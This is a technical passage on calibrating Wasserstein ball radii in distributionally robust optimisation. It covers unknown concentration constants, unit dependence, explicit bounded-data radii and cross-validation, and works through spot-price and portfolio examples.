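For a standard normal variable and a = 1.5, A is about 6.2. The inequality then allows at most about one outcome in 12,000 to lie beyond t = 5. If A were a million, the right-hand side at t = 5 would be about 14, which places no limit on a probability because probabilities never exceed 1. A valid radius must account for everything the inequality permits, so a larger A means a larger radius.

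A has a milder effect than its size suggests. The part of the proof that handles large distances works only above a threshold, which for type 1 is 2·(E‖ξ‖ + (2·log A)^(1/a)). Because this threshold contains log A rather than A, a rough upper limit on A would be enough for many purposes, but the user still has to find one.

### Why data cannot supply the limit

Suppose that P puts probability 0.029 on a point at distance R from the origin and the rest on the origin. All 100 points in a sample then lie at the origin with probability 0.971^100, or about 5.3%. In that case, the empirical distribution puts all its weight on the origin. Turning it into P means moving a mass of 0.029 over a distance R, so the Wasserstein distance between the two is 0.029R.

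Any rule that computes a radius from the data gives some radius r for a sample of 100 zeros. If r is finite and R is larger than r/0.029, the ball misses P whenever the sample is all zeros. For r = 1, R = 35 is large enough, and for r = 100, R = 3,500 is. The sample is all zeros 5.3% of the time, so coverage is below 95%.

Each of these distributions has bounded support, so each satisfies the light-tail condition for every exponent a. But A can be arbitrarily large. At R = 35 and a = 1.5, A is roughly 10^88, yet the same 100 zeros could have come from a distribution with A = 1.

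More data do not remove the problem. With 10,000 samples, the data are still all zeros about 5.5% of the time if the nonzero outcome has probability 0.00029 instead of 0.029. For a radius of 1 to be too small, R must then be about 3,500 rather than 35. The unseen outcome has to be rarer when the sample is larger, but it can be far enough away to compensate.

A user might object that real data are never all zero. The argument works just as well if we start from any distribution P₀ of ordinary outcomes and add a small probability q of an outcome at distance R:

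1. With probability (1 − q)^N, the sample contains only ordinary outcomes. It then looks exactly like a sample from P₀.
2. For any such sample with a finite radius, the ball misses the true distribution once R is large enough.
3. So, as R grows, the failure probability rises to at least (1 − q)^N times the probability that the rule gives a finite radius on data from P₀.
4. Since q can be as small as we like, a rule with 95% coverage for every distribution can give a finite radius on at most 5% of the datasets from P₀.

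A rule that is valid without any tail assumption must therefore give an infinite radius at least 95% of the time, even on well-behaved data.

If the cost can grow without limit, the problem remains even when the user gives up coverage and asks only for a reliable certificate. Suppose the cost is ξ itself and the user has no decision to make. The certificate for 100 zeros is then r, while the true expected cost is 0.029R, which is larger. The example no longer works if the cost has a known upper limit, because a rare outcome can then add only a limited amount to the expected cost.

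After observing 100 zeros, the user can say with 95% confidence that the probability of any other outcome is below 3%. But the Wasserstein distance multiplies probability by distance, and the sample contains no information about how far from zero those other outcomes are.

*A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives a one-dimensional example of what it takes to turn probabilities into distances. It uses a stricter version of the Wasserstein distance, which measures the farthest that any mass has to move rather than the average. If P has a density of at least f on a bounded interval, a valid radius is

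(1/f)·√(log(2/β)/(2N)).

The square root can be computed without knowing P, but f depends on P and, according to the paper, is usually unknown. For 100 spot prices that are uniform between 0 and 18, f is 1/18 and the 95% radius is about 2.4. A user who knows only that the density is at least 1/180 gets a radius of 24, larger than the whole price range.

A limit on the tail must therefore come from outside the data. It might be the capacity of a reservoir or a price cap in an electricity market. In the example with 100 zeros, suppose the user knows that A is at most 6.2 with a = 1.5. The distribution in that example has A = 0.971 + 0.029·exp(R^1.5), so R can be at most 3.0, and the distance that the radius has to cover is at most 0.087. If the limit on A were a million, about 160,000 times higher, R could be at most 6.7 and the distance at most 0.19, which is only about twice as large.

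### Estimating A from the sample

A is the expected value of exp(‖ξ‖^a), and averaging this quantity over the observations gives the most misleading estimate when the sample has missed the tail, which is also when the user most needs a large radius. For example, a sample of 100 zeros gives an estimate of exactly 1, whatever R is.

The estimate is poor even for normal data. For a standard normal variable ξ, the moment A = E[exp(|ξ|^1.5)] is 6.2, and about 29% of it comes from outcomes more than three standard deviations from the mean. These have a probability of 0.27%, so about three in four samples of 100 observations contain none. The standard deviation of exp(|ξ|^1.5) is about 1,400, so an average of 100 observations would have a standard error of 140. Most of that variance comes from outcomes around nine standard deviations from the mean, which will never appear in a sample. The average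 will therefore usually be too low, and the spread of the observed values will not reveal the error.

A user can't determine the exponent a from the sample either. With a = 2, the moment of a standard normal variable is infinite, because exp(ξ²) grows faster than the normal density falls. But the average of exp(ξ²) over any dataset is finite. A user who tries several exponents and keeps one with a reasonable-looking average could easily choose one for which the theorem does not apply.

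Fitting a curve to the largest observations and extrapolating it may give a better estimate, but it assumes that outcomes beyond the largest observation follow the same curve. This assumption about P can be sensible, but the guarantee then depends on it.

### Why the units change the answer

The definition of A takes the exponential of a quantity with units, so the value of A depends on how the data are recorded. To show how much, the table gives the average of exp(‖ξ‖^1.5) over the factory's four spot prices (6, 8, 9 and 13) for three ways of recording them.

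| How the factory records the price | Sample average of exp(‖ξ‖^1.5) |
|---|---|
| In euros | 5.7 × 10^19 |
| In hundreds of euros | 1.03 |
| In euros above or below the contract price of 10 | 795 |

In the first row, the highest price accounts for all but about two billionths of the average. The last row changes only the point from which the factory measures prices. Shifting every outcome by the same amount leaves all Wasserstein distances unchanged, but it changes A by many orders of magnitude.

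The constant c2 also has units, because the exponent c2·N·ε^k, where k is again max(m, 2), must be a pure number. Switching from euros to cents multiplies ε by 100, so c2 must be divided by 100^k to keep the bound the same. This factor is 10,000 at m = 1 and 10^20 at m = 10. Calling a value of c2 large or small is therefore meaningless unless the units are given.

The switch at ε = 1 has the same origin. Fournier and Guillin require E[exp(γ‖ξ‖^a)] to be finite, where the extra parameter γ has units that cancel those of ‖ξ‖^a. Their proof rescales the data to set γ = 1. In the version that starts with γ = 1, a distance of 1 means one unit of whatever the user recorded.

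A user can make the choice explicit by fixing a typical size s before seeing the data and dividing every observation by it. The user must then multiply the radius from the formula by s, and the switch occurs at ε = s. This puts the problem on a sensible scale but does not determine how heavy the tail is on that scale.

If the user knows a bounded set that contains the data, its size provides the scale. *Data-driven ambiguity sets with probabilistic guarantees for dynamic processes* (2019) states a concentration inequality that explicitly includes half the diameter of the distribution's support. The remaining constants depend only on the dimension and the type of Wasserstein distance, so the user needs neither a nor A.

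### The numerical factors in the proof

A user who does know a and A could in principle derive c1 and c2 by working through the proof. Fournier and Guillin do not do so, and their symbols for constants often change value from one line to the next. *Dynamics of Data-driven Ambiguity Sets for Hyperbolic Conservation Laws with Uncertain Inputs* (2020) notes that working out the constants for all dimensions and types "can become cumbersome".

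Some of the factors are easy to find, and they are large. Let D be half the weighted sum of discrepancies between P and P̂ over the grids of cubes in the previous section. It never exceeds 1 for data in a cube with sides of length 2. For type 1, the proof uses

W(P, P̂) ≤ 3·2^(1+m/2)·D.

At m = 10, the factor is 192. The proof then halves the permitted distance to treat the shells separately from what happens inside them, and halves it again to return from a random sample size to a fixed one. Together with the factor of 192, these two halvings multiply the radius by 768, which is equivalent to dividing c2 by 768^10, or about 7 × 10^28.

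Part of the factor 192 is easy to avoid. The proof uses 2^(1+m/2) as the diameter of the cube, which is 64 at m = 10. The Euclidean diameter is 2√10, or about 6.3, so a factor of 19 would be enough. No mass ever has to move farther than the diameter, so a bound larger than that is useless. For a uniform distribution on the cube, the bound with the factor 192 is on average larger than the diameter until N passes 10^16. With a factor of 19, it drops below the diameter at about two million samples.

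The constant c1 is also large because the theorem has to hold for every N and every ε, including combinations for which the main argument fails. To cover those cases, Fournier and Guillin make c1 large enough that the bound on the failure probability exceeds 1 and is therefore trivially true. This works well for proving a theorem about rates, but it makes c1 much larger than necessary for the sample sizes that a user cares about.

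Other finite-sample bounds for choosing the radius often have the same problems. *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* (Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen, 2021) reports that such bounds usually require bounded data or tails no heavier than a normal distribution's, and that their constants tend to be pessimistic or hard to compute for a given problem.

### Three reasons the formula is too cautious

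Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn, who introduced the formula to DRO, advise against using it in practice. They give three reasons why it leads to over-conservative decisions:

- With constants computed from the proof, the ball is larger than necessary. It misses P with a probability far below β.
- Even when the ball misses P, the certificate may still be an upper bound on the best achievable cost.
- The formula ignores the observed data, apart from their number. A radius that varies with the sample would make better use of them.

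Finding the best possible c1 and c2 would remove only the first of these. Even then, the radius would usually be too large for the distribution at hand, because the same constants have to work for every distribution with the given a and A. For example, at a = 1.5, a standard normal variable has A = 6.2, and so does a variable that is about 3.0 with probability 2.9% and 0 otherwise. The formula gives both the same radius, which has to be large enough for whichever is harder to estimate.

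The other two reasons concern what the formula leaves out. Blanchet and colleagues object that a radius chosen for coverage ignores the loss function, although the loss determines which errors in the distribution matter. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision Making*, makes the same objection about the data.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn recommend calibrating the radius by bootstrapping or cross-validation instead. These methods avoid the constants, but they don't provide the formula's finite-sample guarantee.

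### How much a wrong value of c2 matters

The table shows the radius for N = 1,000, β = 5% and c1 = 2, with c2 ranging over a factor of 10,000.

| Dimension m | ε if c2 = 0.01 | ε if c2 = 1 | ε if c2 = 100 | Largest ε divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.061 | 0.006 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 22 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.33 | 0.13 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.36 | 2.5 |

In the formula, c2 appears only in the product c2·N, so not knowing c2 to within a factor of 100 is like not knowing whether the dataset has 1,000 observations or 100,000. This makes a great difference in one dimension. Knowing c2 precisely would help a user as much as a huge increase in data, so finding a better constant is worth a lot of effort.

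In ten dimensions, not knowing c2 matters much less, because changing either c2 or the amount of data has little effect on the radius. Even c2 = 100 gives a radius of 0.36, and c2 would have to be about 5 billion to match the radius of 0.061 that c2 = 1 gives in one dimension. The main obstacle here is the rate N^(−1/10), which would remain even if the constants were known.

This comparison assumes the same relative error in c2 at every dimension, which is reasonable only once the user has settled the scale of the data. If the user misjudges the typical size s by a factor of 10, the radius is wrong by a factor of 10 in every dimension, because c2 is proportional to s^(−k). Likewise, the factor of 768 from the proof multiplies the radius by 768 at m = 10, because it enters c2 as a tenth power and the tenth root cancels that power.

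The constant c1 matters less because the formula takes its logarithm. Raising c1 from 2 to 2,000 increases the radius by 70% at m = 1 and by 11% at m = 10.

### What happens if a user sets the constants to 1

With c1 = c2 = 1, the formula becomes ε = (log(1/β)/N)^(1/k), which contains only quantities that the user knows. At m = 1, β = 5% and N = 100, it gives ε = 0.17, but it doesn't specify the unit in which this radius is measured.

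Suppose the spot price is either 4 or 14 euros, with equal probability. If a share Z of the sample falls on the higher price, the Wasserstein distance is 10·|Z − 1/2| euros, so we can compute the coverage of any radius exactly from the binomial distribution. The smallest radius that gives at least 95% coverage with 100 samples is 1 euro. The next table shows what the shortcut gives.

| Unit in which the user records prices | Radius from the shortcut, in euros | Actual coverage |
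|---|---|---|
| Cents | 0.0017 | 8% |
| Euros | 0.17 | 24% |
| Tens of euros | 1.7 | over 99.9% |
| Hundreds of euros | 17 | 100% |

All four users have the same data and ask for the same 95% confidence. The first user's ball contains P only when the sample splits exactly 50 to 50. The last user's radius is larger than the gap between the two prices, so the ball contains P for any sample. Recording prices in tens of euros happens to work because the two prices are then one unit apart.

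In higher dimensions, the shortcut can reduce coverage to zero. At m = 10 and N = 1,000, it gives a radius of 0.56. Any 1,000 points are at least 0.41 away from the uniform distribution on a ten-dimensional unit cube, as noted in the previous section. If P is uniform on a cube with sides of length 2, the distance is at least 0.82, so a ball of radius 0.56 around the data can never contain P.

With the shortcut, β also loses its meaning as a failure probability. Lowering β from 5% to 0.1% still increases the radius by about half at m = 1, but the failure probability is unknown at either radius. A radius reported as coming from this formula "at the 95% level" is best treated as a hand-picked number.

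*Dynamics of Data-driven Ambiguity Sets* points out that, at a fixed confidence level, the ratio between the radii for any two sample sizes is explicit even when the constants are unknown. The amount of data needed to halve the radius therefore does not depend on c1 or c2, provided both sample sizes are large enough for the first line of the formula to apply. A user with a valid radius from the formula at one sample size can scale it to another. If the first radius came from tuning, the scaled radius is a reasonable starting point for further tuning, but it has no guarantee.

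## Computing a radius when the range of the data is known

If a user knows a bounded set that contains every possible outcome, they can compute a valid radius with no unknown constants. A market share, for example, always lies between 0 and 1. The set must include all outcomes that could occur, not only those observed so far.

Let D be the diameter of the set in the maximum norm, where the distance between two outcomes is the largest difference in any one coordinate. The radius is the sum of two terms:

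ε = (bound on the average distance between P and P̂) + D·√(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

The first term covers a typical dataset. The second covers the possibility that this dataset is worse than average.

### The average distance

Fournier and Guillin's theorem does not specify its constants. Fournier (2022) works them out for the average distance in *Convergence of the Empirical Measure in Expected Wasserstein Distance*, on the grounds that applied scientists seem to need explicit values. He says the paper contains more careful computation but no new ideas.

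The table gives the bounds for D = 1 and the radii that follow from them at β = 5%. For any other D, the bounds and radii are D times those in the table.

| Dimension m | Average distance is at most | ε at N = 100 | ε at N = 1,000 | ε at N = 10,000 | ε at N = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.42/N^(1/2) | 0.36 | 0.115 | 0.036 | 0.012 |
| 2 | (0.73·ln N + 1)/N^(1/2) | 0.56 | 0.23 | 0.090 | 0.034 |
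| 3 | 3.72/N^(1/3) | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.084 |
| 5 | 2.09/N^(1/5) | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| 9 | 1.82/N^(1/9) | over 1 | 0.88 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

These numbers can be compared with D, the largest possible distance between two distributions on the set. A radius of D is always valid, but only because the ball then contains every distribution on the set. Zhao and Guan (2018) show in *Data-driven risk-averse stochastic optimization with Wasserstein metric* that as the radius grows, the worst-case cost of a decision rises from its sample average to its cost under the single worst outcome, at which point the data no longer affect the decision.

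The radius of 0.88 at m = 9 is close to this extreme. If 1,000 samples are spread evenly over the cube, the distribution farthest from them puts all its probability on one corner and is only about 0.9 away, so the ball excludes almost no distribution on the cube. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 590 samples at m = 1, 51,000 at m = 3 and 2·10^11 at m = 9.

Fournier's proof uses the same nested grids of cubes as the original theorem, but with a cheaper transport plan. Take D = 1, so that the cubes at level ℓ have sides of 2^(−ℓ). The plan leaves as much mass as possible inside each sub-cube and moves only the excess, within the cube one level up. On average, the share of mass that moves inside the level-ℓ cubes is at most

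½·√(2^(m(ℓ+1))/N),

and it travels at most 2^(−ℓ). At m = 1, successive levels contribute 0.71, 0.5, 0.35, 0.25 and so on, all divided by √N, and the sum is 2.42/√N. From m = 3 up, the contributions grow with the level. But each unit of mass moves at only one level, so the shares can't add up to more than 1, and this keeps the total finite.

For m = 10, Fournier's constant is 1.81, and the resulting bound drops below the diameter of the cube at about 380 samples. The bound taken from the original proof in the previous section, also for m = 10, stayed above the diameter until N passed 10^16.

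### The variation around the average

The second term comes from McDiarmid's bounded-difference inequality. Suppose that changing any one of N independent inputs changes a quantity by at most c. Then the probability that the quantity exceeds its mean by t or more is at most exp(−2t²/(N·c²)).

Here the quantity is W(P, P̂) and the inputs are the samples. Replacing one sample moves a mass of 1/N over a distance of at most D, so by the triangle inequality W(P, P̂) changes by at most D/N. The steps are then:

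1. Put c = D/N into the inequality, which gives a probability of at most exp(−2N·t²/D²).
2. Set this equal to β and solve, which gives t = D·√(ln(1/β)/(2N)).

With 1,000 samples and β = 5%, t is 0.039·D in every dimension. At m = 9, t is less than a twentieth of the radius, so lowering β to 0.1% increases t to 0.059·D but increases the radius only from 0.88 to 0.90.

### A sharper radius in one dimension

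On a line, the Wasserstein distance equals the area between the cumulative distribution functions of P and P̂. Over an interval of length D, this area is at most D times the largest vertical gap between the two curves. The Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, with the constant that Pascal Massart proved in 1990, says that this gap exceeds t with probability at most 2·exp(−2N·t²). Setting that equal to β gives

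ε = D·√(ln(2/β)/(2N)).

For 1,000 samples and β = 5%, this radius is 0.043·D, compared with 0.115·D from the two-term formula. It is always the better choice when there is a single uncertain quantity.

The formula is also close to the best possible. In the previous section, where the spot price was either 4 or 14 euros, 95% coverage with 100 samples required a radius of 1 euro. With D = 10, the formula gives 1.36 euros.

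Most of the improvement comes from the average distance. At any point, the average gap between the two curves is at most 1/(2√N), so the average area between them is at most 0.5·D/√N. Fournier's constant of 2.42 is therefore almost five times as large as it needs to be when m = 1.

Suppose that market rules keep the factory's spot price between 0 and 20 euros, so D = 20. With its four observed prices, the 95% radius is 13.6 euros. The factory switches to the contract at any radius above 1, so it signs the contract. If it had 1,000 independent prices with the same average of 9, the radius would be 0.86, and it would buy on the spot market with a certificate of 9.86. The radius falls below 1 at 738 prices. With the two-term formula, the factory would need more than 5,300 prices to choose the spot market.

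### How much better could the constants be?

Fournier compares the constants with a lower bound based on a result by Luschgy and Pagès. For the uniform distribution on a cube with D = 1 and m of 3 or more, the average distance is at least about 0.44/N^(1/m) when N is large enough. The constants are therefore at most about 5.6 times too large for m of 4 or more, and at most 8.3 times too large at m = 3. Fournier hopes that these factors are pessimistic, because the lower bound allows the N points to have whatever weights fit P best, while the empirical distribution gives each point a weight of 1/N.

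A factor of this size matters because the radius shrinks slowly with N. At m = 9, the constant is at most 3.8 times too large, but reducing the radius by a factor of 3.8 through more data would take about 180,000 times as many samples. Even a perfect constant would not make the method practical at m = 9, because the lower bound implies that, for the uniform distribution, bringing the average distance down to 0.1 takes at least about 1.2 million samples.

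Recent work has improved the rate more than the constants. Dedecker and colleagues, whose 2026 bound uses the covering dimension, say they could have given explicit constants but did not try to optimise them. They call the search for optimal constants an important topic that may need different proof techniques, and cite Fournier's paper as a first step. *Convergence of Empirical Measures for i.i.d. samples in W^(−α, p)* (2025) gives a bound with an explicit constant and a rate of N^(−1/2) in every dimension, but the bound is in a negative Sobolev norm. That norm is weaker than the Wasserstein distance, so the bound can't serve as the radius of a Wasserstein ball.

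### Choosing the norm

The maximum norm suits the proof because cubes are easy to cut into smaller cubes. For the Euclidean norm, a user can multiply the radius by √m, because the Euclidean distance between two points is at most √m times the largest coordinate difference. For the norm that adds up the coordinate differences, the factor is m.

These conversions never improve the certificate. Suppose the cost is linear and a unit change in coordinate j changes it by s_j. The steepest slope is the sum of the |s_j| under the maximum norm and the largest |s_j| under the sum norm. Since the sum is at most m times the largest, converting from the maximum norm to the sum norm never lowers the penalty ε·κ.

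The choice of norm can also affect the decision. For an investor who can't sell short, the portfolio weights are nonnegative and add up to 1. Under the maximum norm, the penalty ε·κ on the expected loss is then the same for every portfolio, so it doesn't encourage diversification. Under the sum norm, the penalty pushes the investor towards an equal split, as in Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's simulation, but the certificate is looser.

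If the quantities have very different ranges, the user should first divide each by its own range. Otherwise D is the widest range, and the radius is far too large for the quantities that vary little. After the division, D is 1 and the slopes have to be measured in the new units.

The user should also restrict the ambiguity set to distributions on the known set. P is one of these, so coverage stays the same, and the worst-case cost cannot increase.

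### Using more knowledge than the range

For data known to lie on a lower-dimensional surface, Fournier quotes a formula by Le Gouic that needs only covering numbers. Let n(u) be the number of balls of radius u needed to cover the set. For the type-1 distance and any whole number k ≥ 0, the average distance is at most

2·[D·2^(1−k) + (2/√N)·∫ √(n(u) − 1) du],

where the integral runs from D·2^(−k−1) to D/2. The user computes this for several values of k and keeps the smallest result. McDiarmid's term stays as it was.

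The ten bond prices from an earlier section depend on three interest-rate factors. If (D/u)³ balls are enough to cover the surface, then with 100,000 samples the best choice in Le Gouic's formula is k = 5, and the average distance is at most 0.29·D. Fournier's bound, which ignores the surface and uses all ten dimensions, is 0.57·D. With only 1,000 samples, Le Gouic's formula gives 1.15·D, which is worse than Fournier's 0.91·D. Le Gouic's formula has a better rate but larger constants, so it gives the smaller bound only with enough data.

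Independence between the quantities can help even more. If the nine coordinates of ξ are independent, a user can estimate each one separately and centre the ball on the product of the nine empirical distributions. The steps are:

1. Apply the one-dimensional formula to each coordinate with a failure probability of β/9. At N = 1,000 and β = 5%, this gives a radius of 0.054 for each.
2. Add the nine radii, which gives 0.49. Transporting each coordinate separately moves the product of the estimates onto P at no more than this cost.

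This is much less than 0.88, and it shrinks as N^(−1/2). But the new centre has up to 1,000^9 support points, so the worst-case problem is too large to solve by listing them. The guarantee also fails if the coordinates are dependent.

### Unbounded data with a known moment

Fournier's bounds extend to unbounded data if the user knows an upper limit M on the expectation of ‖ξ − ξ₀‖^q, for some fixed point ξ₀ and a large enough q. The requirement is q > 2 in one and two dimensions, and q > m/(m − 1) from three up. The bound on the average distance is then the entry in the table for D = 1, multiplied by

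2·M^(1/q)·θ,

where θ is an explicit factor that falls towards 1 as q grows. A θ of at most 2 requires q to be about 10 at m = 1, 7.3 at m = 3 and 6.1 at m = 9. Getting θ down to 1.25 takes moments of order 40, 30 and 25. Few users could defend a limit on a moment that high unless they already knew a bound on the data.

For a standard normal variable, the tenth moment M is 945, so M^(1/10) is about 2. The average distance is then at most 19/√N, or 0.60 with 1,000 samples. The actual average is about 0.04, so the bound is about fifteen times too large. Fournier admits that the numerical results for unbounded data do not look very favourable.

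McDiarmid's inequality no longer applies, because replacing one sample can now change the distance by any amount. A weaker argument still works if the user has a limit on the variance σ². In one dimension, the Efron–Stein inequality bounds the variance of W(P, P̂) by σ²/N. Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided version of Chebyshev's, then gives the second term of the radius as

σ·√((1/β − 1)/N).

For the normal example this is 0.14, which brings the radius to 0.74. At β = 0.1%, the second term alone would be 1.0, because it grows like 1/√β rather than √(ln(1/β)).

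### Other explicit formulas

Several papers on robust optimisation contain their own closed-form radii. The table compares four of them for data in an m-dimensional cube, with 1,000 samples and β = 5%. It gives each radius as a fraction of the cube's diameter in the norm that the formula uses.

| Formula | Stated assumption | m = 3 | m = 9 | Valid under that assumption? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fournier's average plus McDiarmid | bounded data | 0.41 | 0.88 | yes |
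| Boskos and colleagues | bounded data, m at least 3 | 0.84 | 16 | yes |
| Ji and Lejeune | finitely many possible outcomes | 0.20 | 0.20 | no |
| Zhao and Guan, preprint | bounded data | 0.077 | 0.077 | no |

The second row comes from Boskos, Cortés and Martínez (2021), in *High-Confidence Data-Driven Ambiguity Sets for Time-Varying Linear Systems*. They also add a term for the average to a term for the variation, using older results by Dereich and colleagues and by Boissard and Le Gouic. For the type-1 distance and a cube with sides of length D, their radius in the Euclidean norm is

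D·(C·N^(−1/m) + √m·√(2·ln(1/β)/N)),

where C = √m·2^((m−2)/2)·(1/(1 − 2^(1−m/2)) + 2).

The second term is exactly twice what McDiarmid's inequality gives. The larger problem is C, which grows exponentially with m. It is 13 at m = 3 and 105 at m = 9, compared with 6.4 and 5.5 for Fournier's constants after conversion to the Euclidean norm. At m = 9, the first term falls below the diameter only after about 8·10^13 samples. The paper suggests treating one- or two-dimensional data as three-dimensional, which makes the radius larger than necessary.

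A user can also merge the two terms into the single exponential of the earlier sections, which gives numerical values for c1 and c2. For the maximum norm with D = 1 and m = 3, combining Fournier's bound with McDiarmid's gives c2 = 0.5 and c1 = e^103. The constant c1 is so large because it includes the effect of the whole average distance, which the two-term formula handles separately. At N = 1,000, the merged formula gives a radius of 0.60, compared with 0.41 from the two-term formula, so there is no reason to merge the terms.

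Merging Boskos and colleagues' two terms in the same way gives c1 = e^224 at m = 3 and a Euclidean radius of 2.1, compared with 1.46 when the terms are computed separately and added. Entering 224 instead of e^224 gives a radius of 0.70, which the proof does not support.

In their simulations of a power network with batteries, Boskos and colleagues used smaller radii than their own formula gives. The simulations used the type-2 distance, with an extra allowance for measurement noise. With 10 samples, the formula gives a radius of more than 3.2, but they set it to 0.05. The certificate still held in 98 of 100 runs, and it held in every run with 40 and 160 samples, where the radii were even smaller. They list four reasons why the formula is conservative, including the unequal ranges of the quantities and the independence of the batteries, which they had not used. The simulations show how small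 a radius can be when the user needs only a reliable certificate, but the choice of 0.05 has no finite-sample guarantee.

### Two formulas that leave out the average

Chen and Paschalidis (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Learning*, present two much smaller radii as practical alternatives to the theorem with unknown constants. Both are for bounded data with finitely many possible outcomes. With D again the diameter, Ji and Lejeune's formula is

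ε = (D + 3/4)·(ln(1/β)/N + 2·√(ln(1/β)/N)),

and Zhao and Guan's is

ε = D·√(2·ln(1/β)/N).

Chen and Paschalidis say that the second converges more slowly, but both shrink as N^(−1/2), and the second is always smaller.

The first formula is flawed because it adds a pure number to a length. For 1,000 spot prices between 0 and 20 euros, the 95% radius is 2.3 euros. If the factory records the same prices in thousands of euros, the radius becomes 87 euros, more than four times the range.

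The second formula fails for some continuous distributions when m is 3 or more, although Zhao and Guan's preprint states it for a general m-dimensional set and explicitly includes continuous distributions. As an earlier section showed, the distance from N points to the uniform distribution on a cube is at least of order N^(−1/m), so a radius that shrinks as N^(−1/2) must eventually be too small. Comparing volumes in the maximum norm shows that, at β = 5%, coverage is exactly zero from 78 samples on when m = 9, and from about 77,000 samples on when m = 3.

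The formula is the same as the second term of Boskos and colleagues, except for their conversion to the Euclidean norm. It covers the variation around the average distance but leaves out the average. In one dimension it happens to be safe at the usual confidence levels, because it is 1.8 times the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz radius at β = 5%. The version that Zhao and Guan published in 2018 replaces the formula with the theorem of Fournier and Guillin, with unspecified constants.

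### Why finite support is different, and when it helps

Both formulas can still fail when there are finitely many outcomes, because the radius needed depends on the number of outcomes K, which neither formula includes. Suppose a survey asks nine yes/no questions, coded as 0 and 1, and all 512 combinations of answers are equally likely. Any two different combinations are 1 apart in the maximum norm. With 1,000 respondents, the average distance between P and P̂ is 0.28. Zhao and Guan's radius is 0.077 and Ji and Lejeune's is 0.20. By McDiarmid's inequality, both have coverage below 1 in 100,000.

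Ji and Lejeune derive their formula from an extension of Sanov's theorem, which omits factors that change more slowly than exponentially as N grows. When β is fixed at a value like 5%, those factors largely determine the radius.

A correct version is easy to derive. Turning P̂ into P requires moving half of the total discrepancy Σ|P(k) − P̂(k)|, over a distance of at most D. Each term in the sum is on average at most √(P(k)(1 − P(k))/N). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average distance is then at most (D/2)·√((K − 1)/N). Adding McDiarmid's term gives

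ε = D·(½·√((K − 1)/N) + √(ln(1/β)/(2N))).

This radius is valid for every distribution on K known points, in any dimension, and it shrinks as N^(−1/2). Le Gouic's formula gives the same rate, since K balls always cover K points, but its constant is four times larger.

For the survey, the radius is 0.40, less than half the 0.88 for general data in nine dimensions. At β = 5% and with up to six outcomes, Zhao and Guan's formula gives a radius at least as large as this formula does, so it is valid in those cases.

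The advantage disappears when K is much larger than N. K is finite for any data stored on a computer, but it is already a billion when each respondent gives nine ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. With 1,000 respondents, the formula gives a radius about 500 times the diameter, and the user is better off treating the data as continuous.

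## Choosing the radius by holdout or cross-validation

A user who cannot bound the data, or whose valid radius is too large to be useful, can tune ε instead. The user solves the DRO problem at many radii on one part of the data, then picks the radius whose decision has the lowest loss on the rest. Tuning targets out-of-sample performance directly, rather than coverage.

### The two procedures

The holdout method splits the data once:

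1. Choose a grid of candidate radii, including zero.
2. Split the N samples at random into a training part, often 80% of them, and a validation part.
3. For each radius, solve the DRO problem with the ball centred on the empirical distribution of the training part.
4. Average the cost of each decision over the validation samples. This average is the radius's score.
5. Choose the radius with the lowest score.
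6. Solve the problem again at this radius with all N samples, and report the new decision and its certificate.

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn leave out step 6 and report the decision already computed from the training part. This wastes a fifth of the data, but it keeps the validation samples from influencing any of the candidate decisions.

In k-fold cross-validation, the user divides the samples into k equal parts and repeats steps 3 and 4 k times, using a different part for validation each time. The user can then average the k scores of each radius and choose the radius with the lowest average, or choose the best radius in each fold and average those k radii, as Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn do. In both cases, the user then solves the problem again with all N samples.

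The two rules can disagree. Suppose the factory leaves out one of its four spot prices at a time, so k = 4. It buys on the spot market if the average of the other three prices plus ε is below 10, and signs the contract otherwise. The table shows what it pays when the spot price is the one left out.

| Price left out | Average of the other three | Cost at ε = 0.3 | Cost at ε = 0.8 | Cost at ε = 1.5 | Cost at ε = 2.5 |
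|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10.00 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 8 | 9.33 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 9 | 9.00 | 9 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 13 | 7.67 | 13 | 13 | 13 | 10 |
| Average | | 10 | 10.5 | 10.75 | 10 |

Averaging the scores gives a tie between the smallest and the largest radius, which lead to opposite decisions on the full data. Averaging the radii, with ties going to the smaller radius, gives (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 2.5)/4 = 0.85. That radius scores 10.5, which is worse than either tied radius.

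The intermediate radii score badly because leaving out the highest price lowers the training average. The spot market therefore looks most attractive in the training data for the fold where it is the worst choice. With hundreds of prices, this effect would be small because leaving out a fold would barely change the average.

### The portfolio experiment

Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn tested both procedures on the ten-asset market described earlier. The average return rises from 3% for the first asset to 30% for the tenth. Each asset's return is the sum of a shock common to all the assets and a shock of its own, both normally distributed. The investor can't sell short and has the same objective as before. Its risk term is the conditional value-at-risk, which is the average of the worst 20% of losses.

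The grid had 28 radii: zero, 0.001 to 0.009, 0.01 to 0.09 and 0.1 to 0.9. Refining or extending it made little difference. They simulated 200 datasets for each sample size and tuned the radius in three ways:

- by holdout, with 80% of the data for training and 20% for validation
- by 5-fold cross-validation
- by choosing the radius that really was best for each dataset, which they found by evaluating every candidate portfolio on 200,000 new samples.

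An investor can't use the third method, but it shows the best result that any tuning method could achieve. The paper compares the results with those from SAA and from a different ambiguity set, which is based on a goodness-of-fit test called LCX and whose size was tuned in the same ways.

With holdout, the Wasserstein portfolios tended to do better out of sample than both alternatives. SAA's reported cost was too optimistic, as the optimiser's curse predicts, while the Wasserstein certificates were conservative. Cross-validation improved out-of-sample performance slightly and made the certificates considerably more reliable. One possible reason is that a single split can yield a radius of zero, which gives the SAA certificate, whereas an average of five radii is zero only if all five are. Cross-validation with five folds takes five times as much computation as holdout. With 28 radii, the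 investor solves 140 DRO problems before the final one.

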